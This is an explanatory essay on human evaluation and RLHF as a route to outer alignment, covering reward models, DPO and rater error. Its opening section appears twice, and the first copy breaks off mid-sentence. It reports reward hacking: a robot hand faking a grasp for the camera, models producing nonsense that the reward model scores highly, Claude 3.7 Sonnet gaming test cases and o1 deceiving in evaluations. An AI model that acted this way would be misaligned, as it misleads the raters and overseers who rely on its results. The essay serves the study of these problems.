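# Human evaluation as a way to align AI: rater error, cost and tasks whose results come late

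## What is human evaluation meant to do for outer alignment?

In AI alignment, human evaluation means having people, called raters, judge what an AI system does and training the system towards what they approve of. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a second model to the raters' judgements, then train the system to score well on that model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude.

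Machine learning needs an objective, a quantity that training can increase. Chess has an obvious one, but nobody has a formula for how well an email has been answered, so human evaluation uses a person's judgment instead.

### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment means that the objective developers train a system on matches what they want. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective, rather than something else that correlated with it during training.

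*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced this form of the distinction between outer and inner alignment, and illustrated inner alignment with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and during training every door is red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores, so in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. If the designers wanted it to reach doors, the reward was right and the failure is one of inner alignment. If they had wanted it to find the exit, but rewarded it for reaching any door because that was easier to code, the failure would be one of outer alignment, because an agent that pursued the reward faithfully would still do the wrong thing.

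*Outer vs inner misalignment*, a post on the alignment forums, turns this into a rough test for cases where a system competently does something undesirable. A high reward for that behavior under the original reward function suggests an outer failure, and a low reward suggests an inner one. The test is less clear when the new situation is very unlike training, because even a human evaluator may find several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it.

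A year after the maze paper, Evan Hubinger proposed a stricter definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is trying to do what humans would want. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this definition. Whether human evaluation meets it depends on whether a system that earned the best possible ratings from people would be one they want. It presumably would be if raters never made mistakes.

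Not everybody accepts the split between inner and outer alignment. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, summarises an essay by Alex Turner against the plan to capture what we want in a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and then get an AI to pursue only that. Turner argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, ratings only have to push training in a good direction, and they don't have to amount to a perfect objective. On either view, it matters how wrong ratings can be before they push training in a bad direction.

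### Why not write the objective by hand?

At each step of reinforcement learning, the system receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number. The policy is the trained system seen as a rule that turns situations into actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. Training changes the policy so that its trajectories collect more reward, so the reward has to reflect everything the designers care about.

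It is hard to write a reward function that captures what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures a clean table will often produce behaviour that maximises the function without giving people what they want. Measures that researchers already rely on have the same weakness. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, is a poor proxy for what people want from a translation, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that optimising it directly leads to degenerate results.

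In the best-known demonstration, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simple simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip in two ways. In one, they spent two hours writing the reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the code, which multiplies the robot's backward roll by one plus small bonuses based on its height, its backward slide, and a term that combines motor actions with velocities. In the other, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these judgements, made in less than an hour of the person's time, produced a robot that flipped, landed upright and did it again. The hand-written reward also produced a flip, but OpenAI described it as "a lot less elegant".

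The backflip result is nice but small. It concerns a single behaviour, and the researchers who judged the result more elegant had also supplied the ratings. They write that it is unclear how one would hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours, yet their own code includes a hand-written reward for the backflip that works, though not very well. So the backflip seems awkward to specify rather than impossible. The hand-written formula doesn't refer to the landing or to how the flip looks. To add those things, the programmers would have had to work out, term by term, what a person watching the clip takes in at once.

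The same paper also puts human ratings to a harder test, on tasks that already had a written reward. With a four-legged walker called Ant, human ratings clearly beat artificial ratings computed from the official reward, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The official reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting system outperformed one that the researchers trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own score. But in the arcade game Qbert, the system trained on human ratings never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Human ratings are therefore not generally better than a decent written objective, and they matter most for tasks that lack one,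 which is most of what people would like an AI system to do.

### The argument for human evaluation

The general case for the method can be put as three premises.

1. For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour that they can neither specify in a formula nor demonstrate themselves.
2. Their judgement is the nearest available evidence of what they want.
3. Developers can collect enough of that judgement, and collect it soon enough, to train on it.

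If all of these hold, developers should train on what raters approve.

A system can also learn by imitating people, so the case for relying on recognition needs a reason to reject demonstration as well as specification. Imitation works badly when nobody can perform the task, as with controlling a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like ours. It also tends to keep the system near the level of the person it copies. Leike and colleagues point out that a rater who judges only outcomes leaves the system to work out which actions led to them, so it can find solutions that no rater would have thought of. Their example is move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor.

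Behind this lies an assumption that Leike and colleagues state openly: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Jan Leike has since repeated it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, where he extended it to alignment research itself. Part of the support comes from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, whereas checking a proposed trip is quick, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method for such problems exists. I would not lean on the analogy very far, except that the report's subject is exactly

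## What is human evaluation meant to do for outer alignment?

In AI alignment, human evaluation means having people, called raters, judge what an AI system does and training the system towards what they approve. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a second model to the raters' judgements and train the system to score well on that model. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude.

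Machine learning needs an objective, a quantity that training can increase. That quantity is obvious in chess, but nobody has a formula for how well an email has been answered. Human evaluation uses a person's judgment in place of the formula.

### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment is the question of whether the objective that developers train a system on matches what they want. Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained system pursues that objective, rather than something else that correlated with it during training.

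*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction in this form and illustrated inner misalignment with a maze. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and during training every door is red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. If the designers wanted it to reach doors, the reward was right and the failure is one of inner alignment. If they wanted it to find the exit, but rewarded it for reaching any door because that was easier to code, the failure is one of outer alignment, and an agent that pursued the reward faithfully would still do the wrong thing.

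*Outer vs inner misalignment*, a post on the alignment forums, turns this into a rough test based on how the original reward function would have scored a system's competent but undesirable behavior. A high reward is a sign of an outer failure, and a low reward is a sign of an inner one. The test is less clear when the system is in a situation very unlike training, because even a human evaluator may find several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it.

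A year after the maze paper, Evan Hubinger proposed a stricter definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, has aims that people would not judge harmful. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this definition. For human evaluation, the question is whether a system that earned the best possible ratings from people would be one that those people want. It presumably would be if raters never made mistakes.

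CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from a Berkeley research centre, summarises an essay in which Alex Turner rejects the split between outer and inner alignment. He opposes the plan of capturing what we want in a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and then getting an AI to care about nothing else. Turner argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, ratings only have to push training in a good direction, not amount to a perfect objective. On either view, it matters how wrong ratings can be before they push training in a bad direction.

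### Why not write the objective by hand?

In reinforcement learning, the system receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward at each step. The policy is the trained system seen as a rule that turns situations into actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. Training changes the policy to increase the reward its trajectories collect, so the reward has to reflect everything the designers care about.

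Writing a reward function is hard even for everyday tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot that maximises a simple function that roughly captures a clean table will often fail to do what people want. Existing measures have the same weakness. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, is a poor proxy for what people want from a translation, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that such measures lead to degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

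In the best-known demonstration, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simple simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip. They first spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the code. This reward multiplies the robot's backward roll by the sum of 1, 0.3 times its height, 0.1 times a term that combines the motor actions with velocities, and 0.05 times its backward slide. They also trained the robot from human judgements. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these judgements, made in less than an hour, produced a robot that flipped, landed upright and flipped again. The hand-written reward also produced a flip, but OpenAI described it as "a lot less elegant".

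The result is striking but small. It concerns a single behaviour, and the researchers who found the result more elegant had also supplied the ratings. They write that it is unclear how one would hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours, yet their own code contains one for the backflip, though not a very good one. So the backflip seems awkward to specify rather than impossible. The formula has no term for the landing or for how the flip looks. To add those, the programmers would have had to work out, term by term, what a person watching the clip takes in at once.

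The same paper puts human ratings to a harder test, on tasks that already had a written reward. With a simulated walker called Ant, human ratings clearly beat artificial ratings computed from the official reward, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The official reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting system outperformed one that the researchers trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own score. But in the arcade game Qbert, the system trained on human ratings never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. So human ratings are not generally better than a decent written objective. They matter most for tasks that have none, which probably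 include most of what people want AI systems to do.

### The argument for human evaluation

The general case for the method rests on three premises.

1. For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour that they can neither specify in a formula nor demonstrate themselves.
2. Their judgement is the nearest available evidence of what they want.
3. Developers can collect enough of that judgement, and collect it soon enough, to train on it.

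If all of these hold, developers should train on what raters approve.

The claim about recognition has to address demonstration because a system can also learn by imitating people. Imitation works badly when nobody can perform the task, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. It also tends to keep the system near the level of the person it copies. Leike and colleagues point out that when a rater judges only outcomes, the system has to work out which actions lead to them, so it can find solutions that no rater would have thought of. They hope for solutions like move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games of Go, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor.

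This relies on an assumption Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Jan Leike repeated it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and extended it to alignment research itself. Part of the support comes from computer science. Known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The analogy is limited because a computer checks the trip exactly, while a rater's check of a business plan is far from exact. Leike and colleagues also concede an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as giving it. They think evaluation becomes the easier task again when the user also asks for an explanation. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but less clear for a persuasive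 explanation of a wrong answer.

The claim about evidence is more modest. It holds only that people's verdicts are the closest available evidence of what they want, even if the two differ. Leike and colleagues add a small argument that a correct reward exists wherever acceptable behaviour does. If a reward is given only for histories in which the system behaves acceptably, and at least one such history is possible, then an optimal policy for that reward will produce only acceptable histories. They note that whether a model could learn this reward from an affordable number of judgements is a separate question. They also set aside whose preferences should count, and treat only the case of one system and one user.

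Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will watch and judge. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the system's interactions and used a learned model to score the rest.

Most of the known difficulties concern whether people can recognise good behaviour reliably, affordably and in time. Raters miss errors, see only part of what the system did, or face work too difficult for them to judge. A system in training can come to exploit this (one robot hand learned to look, from the camera's angle, as if it were grasping an object). These problems cast doubt on whether people can recognise good behaviour, and they also make raters' verdicts weaker evidence. Expense and delay instead cast doubt on whether developers can collect enough judgements soon enough. A specialist may be able to judge a piece of work well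 but charge too much for developers to collect thousands of judgements. In an example from Leike and colleagues, somebody who introduces a new gene into an ecosystem may wait years for results to rate.

### Intended value, human rating and predicted rating

It helps to keep three quantities apart. The intended value of a trajectory, *V*, is how good it is by the designers' own lights, supposing they knew everything relevant about it. The human rating, *H*, is what a rater says about it. The predicted rating, *P*, is the output of the reward model, the model that developers fit to the raters' judgements so that it can score behaviour in their place. RLHF trains the system to raise *P*. On a common scale, the amount by which training overrates a trajectory splits into two parts:

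*P* − *V* = (*H* − *V*) + (*P* − *H*)

The rating gap, *H* − *V*, is the raters' own error, and the prediction gap, *P* − *H*, is the reward model's error in predicting their ratings. Suppose an essay relies on an invented source and deserves 3 out of 10. A rater who doesn't check the source gives it 8. The reward model has learned that raters like long, confident essays, so it predicts 9. Training then overrates the essay by 6 points, 5 from the rater's error and 1 from the model's. Inner alignment is a separate problem, because a policy trained to raise *P* may end up pursuing something else.

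More data helps more with the prediction gap than with the rating gap. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. If raters keep judging what the agent currently does, they can spot the exploit and correct the model. This narrows the prediction gap but may not close it, since Casper and colleagues report that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data. The rating gap is harder to narrow. If every rater misses the invented source, another ten thousand ratings will only train the model to reproduce that mistake more accurately.

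A system is reward hacking when it scores well on its training measure without doing what the designers meant the measure to capture. It can do this through either gap. Hacks are hard to rule out in advance because they resemble the brilliant solutions designers hope for. Both score surprisingly well by unexpected means, and they differ only in *V*, which nobody in the training process observes directly.

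The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen even if nothing in the system deliberately exploits the raters' weaknesses. Suppose the predicted rating *P* is the real value *V* plus an error, and that *V* and the error vary independently along bell curves of the same width. When an output's predicted rating is well above average, half of the excess is, on average, error. A developer who keeps the top-scoring output out of a thousand therefore selects for error about as strongly as for quality. If large errors are more common than large differences in real value, error makes up a growing share of the excess at the highest ratings, and further optimisation adds little except error.

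Casper and colleagues note that language models often learn to output nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly, unless they are penalized for drifting from the original model. Hand-written objectives have the same problem, and Casper and colleagues list as one of RLHF's advantages that it can reduce reward hacking compared with them.

### Where the method stands

On the favourable view, human evaluation already largely achieves outer alignment for present systems. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. As long as a person can read a transcript and see whether something went wrong, developers have ground truth, and they can fix the fault and check again. They may need another model's help with long transcripts,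 but in his view only because there is so much to read.

Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, despite bad signs in the early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed test cases, and o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. Gaming test cases is presumably an outer alignment failure, since it earns a high reward, but the faulty measure is an automatic check rather than a human rater.

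Hubinger draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same record. He argued in November 2025 that outer alignment is hard because it requires overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. The work of such systems may be too complex to follow and their faults too subtle to catch, which leaves overseers without ground truth. In his view, success with current models is weak evidence about these harder cases, because those models have posed only the easy version of the problem. How well his argument describes the newest systems depends on how much of their work a person can still follow. Casper and colleagues had already classed people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well as a fundamental limit, meaning that no improvement within RLHF can fully remove it.

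The disagreement is strongest over alignment research. Leike thinks this research is easier to evaluate than to generate, so people could hand much of it to AI systems and check the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this: AI-generated solutions may involve arguments that humans cannot evaluate, and much of the work consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise.

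## How are human judgements turned into a training signal?

RLHF has to turn a person's choice between two pieces of behaviour into a number that reinforcement learning can increase. Most later versions descend from the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip. It uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes what the system observed and did at a single step and predicts the reward for that step. The system learns about its task only from these predictions. In the Atari experiments, the researchers blacked out the score on the screen and withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended, so the system could learn what counted as playing well only from the raters' answers.

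### The 2017 algorithm

Three processes run at once.

1. The policy acts in the game or the robot simulation. The reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips out of the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a rater, who picks the better one.
3. The reward model trains on the raters' answers, and its updated version goes back to scoring the policy.

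These steps run in parallel. According to OpenAI, the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience while the rater spent less than an hour judging the backflip clips.

The raters in the main experiments were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and they had to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the system had got into its situation. They could also answer that the clips were tied or that they couldn't tell. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

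To make better use of the rater's answers, the program trains several copies of the reward model (usually three) on different samples of the comparisons. It then draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and sends the rater the pairs on which the copies' predictions differ most. The researchers found that on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From choices to rewards

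To connect choices to rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over all the steps of each clip, and call the totals *R*₁ and *R*₂. The model then gives the probability that a rater prefers the first clip:

Pr(first preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

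Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, the rater has a 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 73% chance of choosing the first clip. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the researchers shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero before the policy trains on them.

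People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, but under the plain formula, the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 70.8%, and it never rises above 95%, however large the difference between two clips.

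The reward model learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the answers that raters gave:

loss = −*μ*₁ ln Pr(first preferred) − *μ*₂ ln Pr(second preferred)

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and one half each for a tie. With the probability of 70.8%, the possible answers give these losses:

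| Rater's answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| The first clip is better | −ln 0.708 = 0.35 |
| The second clip is better | −ln 0.292 = 1.23 |
| Tie | ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 1.23 = 0.79 |
| Can't tell | None, because the program discards the pair |

If the rater chooses the second clip, training raises the predicted rewards in that clip and lowers those in the first. If the rater calls a tie, training moves the clips' total predicted rewards closer together. The allowance for random answers limits the effect of a single mistake. If the totals differ by 10 and the rater picks the clip with the lower total, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, while the adjusted one gives about 3.

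The reward model learns to score single steps from raters' judgements of whole clips. Over many comparisons, it comes to predict higher rewards for the kinds of step that often appear in the clips raters prefer, and it can then score steps that nobody has watched. This let the Atari experiments use roughly one human answer for every 9,000 steps of play.

The formula also assumes that raters' choices reflect a single underlying scale plus some random noise, so it doesn't account for mistakes they all share. Even random noise can harm learning. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two leading algorithms of this kind on simulated raters with known flaws. Both learned fairly well from correct answers, but often did poorly when the simulated rater reversed 10% of its choices. Their reward models used the plain formula without an allowance for random answers, so I take this as a reason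 to model rater error rather than as evidence that doing so fails. The simulations also support giving raters more than two options. On a difficult task with a four-legged walker, a simulated rater that could declare ties or skip pairs was more useful than one that always chose the better clip.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher official reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels brought the method close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on the official reward. A human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one, except on the Ant task, where human labels were more useful. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than training on the official reward. The researchers suspect that the learned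 reward gave the system more guidance because it also assigned credit to behaviour that usually came before a success.

The seven Atari games were harder, and raters answered 5,500 comparisons for each. On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only matched 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers attribute the shortfall to some mixture of rater mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work, which concentrated labels on a few stretches of play. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even training on synthetic labels never caught up with training on the official score, so rater error can't be the whole explanation there. On Qbert, human labels failed, but synthetic labels eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

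These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average several, and because one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks. Still, the experiments showed that a few hours of untrained people's time could guide a system through millions of steps, at a cost similar to that of the computing.

#### Why comparisons rather than scores?

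A rater could instead give each clip a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently, especially for the robots and for new behaviours like the backflip. Marks are harder to keep consistent because a 6 on Monday has to mean the same as a 6 on Friday, and by then the robot may have improved so much that the old scale no longer makes sense.

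Consistency is not the only reason comparisons can work better than scores. The researchers also trained reward models on perfect scores, computed from the official reward, and on the robotics tasks these models still did much worse than models trained on comparisons. The rewards varied widely in size, which made exact totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires getting the order right. On Atari, where the researchers had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better.

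The researchers also had to compromise on clip length, because longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. On the robotics tasks, judging single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same result. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. If short clips caused the trouble on Qbert, a length that suits most games can be too short for one of them.

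#### Why keep asking?

Training worked badly when Christiano and colleagues used the more convenient method of collecting all the labels first and fitting the reward model once, before training the policy. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

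The early labels came from clips of early play, and a reward model that fits those clips may capture only part of what makes play good. Once the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, where the reward model can only extrapolate. The labels in this test were synthetic and therefore correct, so the endless rallies came entirely from the prediction gap, *P* − *H*, and more careful raters wouldn't have prevented them. Fresh labels do help, because a rater who sees clips of two rallies, only one of which ends in a point, can say which is better.

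### From video clips to written answers

People can also compare a language model's answers. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict text from the internet, to follow instructions.

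OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that the contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts, which gave the process a reasonable starting point. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, as in the robot experiments, but it scored each whole answer instead of each step. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed the pairs from each prompt as a group. Finally, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trained it to raise the score its answers got from the reward model.

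The last stage includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each answer, the policy earns

reward = *r* − *β* ln(*π* / *π*₀)

where *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, *π*₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the reward model gives an answer 2 points. If training has made that answer 1,000 times likelier than it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69, which leaves 1.31. An answer that scores only 1.5 but is no likelier than before then earns more.

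The penalty discourages the policy from producing outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. In the 2017 experiments, much of the protection against unreliable scores came from new labels. OpenAI could also repeat the cycle with new comparisons, but most of its comparisons were of outputs from models that had only learned by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. The penalty seems to be partly a substitute for the missing labels, but it discourages every departure from the starting model, including improvements.

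Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. New contractors who had supplied no training labels had similar preferences, so the preference didn't just reflect the original team's tastes. On tasks where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

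The reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group about 70% of the time, and contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. On ordinary answers, the model therefore looks only slightly worse than a contractor at predicting another contractor's choice. These figures are weaker evidence about the unusual answers that strong optimisation may produce.

The rating gap is harder to see in these numbers, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge two sources of it. The contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. They also put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because they cared most about those. When these goals conflicted, the training labels rewarded helpfulness, which the researchers ranked lower.

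### Training without a separate reward model

The InstructGPT recipe is cumbersome because it involves several large models and the policy has to keep generating answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on the comparisons in a single stage.

The derivation starts from the same penalised objective. For any reward *r*, the policy that does best on it has a known form:

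*π*(answer) = *π*₀(answer) × exp(*r* / *β*) / *Z*

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high rewards. *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the equation can also run backwards, from the policy to the reward:

*r* = *β* ln(*π* / *π*₀) + *β* ln *Z*

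Two answers to the same prompt have the same *Z*, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so *Z* cancels. That difference then depends only on the policy and the starting model. Developers can therefore replace the reward model's score with *β* ln(*π* / *π*₀) and train the policy directly on the raters' choices, using the same kind of loss as before.

Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of the answer a rater preferred and halved that of the rejected one. With *β* at 1, the implied rewards differ by ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. With *β* at 0.1, the same shift corresponds to only 53%, and reaching 80% would require changing the odds between the two answers by a factor of about a million. A small *β* therefore lets the policy move much further on the same evidence. Small changes to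 each word's probability can produce a factor that large, because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of words.

Training raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

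In the DPO paper's tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. DPO's advantage on summaries is small, so I'd put more weight on its simplicity than on its win rate.

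DPO does without a separate reward model but keeps some of the same problems. The policy itself implies a reward, which can be wrong about new answers just as a separate model can. A rater's mistake still pulls the policy in the wrong direction. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, the arrangement that produced the endless rallies in Pong, although its built-in penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers more during training. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation shows up in DPO, and wondered whether a slight decline late in one of their runs was an example.

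### What human preferences still do

Developers now also use training signals other than human preferences. For mathematics and code, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as an attempt to prevent reward hacking, and notes that it doesn't extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible and keeping reward models trained on preferences for things like open-ended helpfulness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another option for open-ended work, in which an AI judge applies a rubric, or list of explicit criteria, to an answer.

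The large laboratories still report using preference data but reveal little about it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" under both text and image data. It also says that training may use chats on which users gave feedback, such as through the thumbs buttons. It doesn't say whether people or AI models expressed the preferences. Google's summary for Gemini (2026) specifies human-preference data as part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, but gives no share. Google also sells preference tuning to its customers, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how they can tune a model on their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

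*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, includes a stage called RLHF that collects no new human feedback. A ready-made reward model supplies every reward. The prompts come from a public dataset that also contains people's choices between answers, but the stage uses only the prompts. Any human judgement in this stage comes indirectly, through the data someone else used to train the reward model.

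## How often are raters wrong, and which errors matter?

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Some of the disagreements were presumably slips by tired or hurried raters. In others, two careful raters probably wanted different things from an answer. Raters also agreed in an unknown number of cases because both made the same mistake.

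Slips, shared mistakes and real disagreements look the same in the data, because each is recorded only as a choice. Telling them apart requires a standard for what counts as a wrong rating. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines the right answer as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. A rating is then a mistake if the rater would take it back under those conditions, and two raters disagree about values if their answers would still differ. According to the article, this idea may not be well defined for real people. Nobody can run the full test, but people can run parts of it, for instance by looking up a fact before they answer.

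### What more raters can fix

Suppose each rater picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three of them err, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

So five raters cut the error rate from 30% to about 16%, and 25 raters cut it to about 2%.

Now suppose that 30% of the items mislead every rater and that raters make no other mistakes. A single rater still errs 30% of the time, and so does a majority vote, however many raters take part. If an item misleads most raters but not all, a majority vote is more likely to get it wrong than a single rater is.

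| Kind of error | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater errs independently, 30% of the time | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 30% of items mislead every rater | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| On one tricky item, each rater has a 60% chance of erring | 60% | 68% | 85% |

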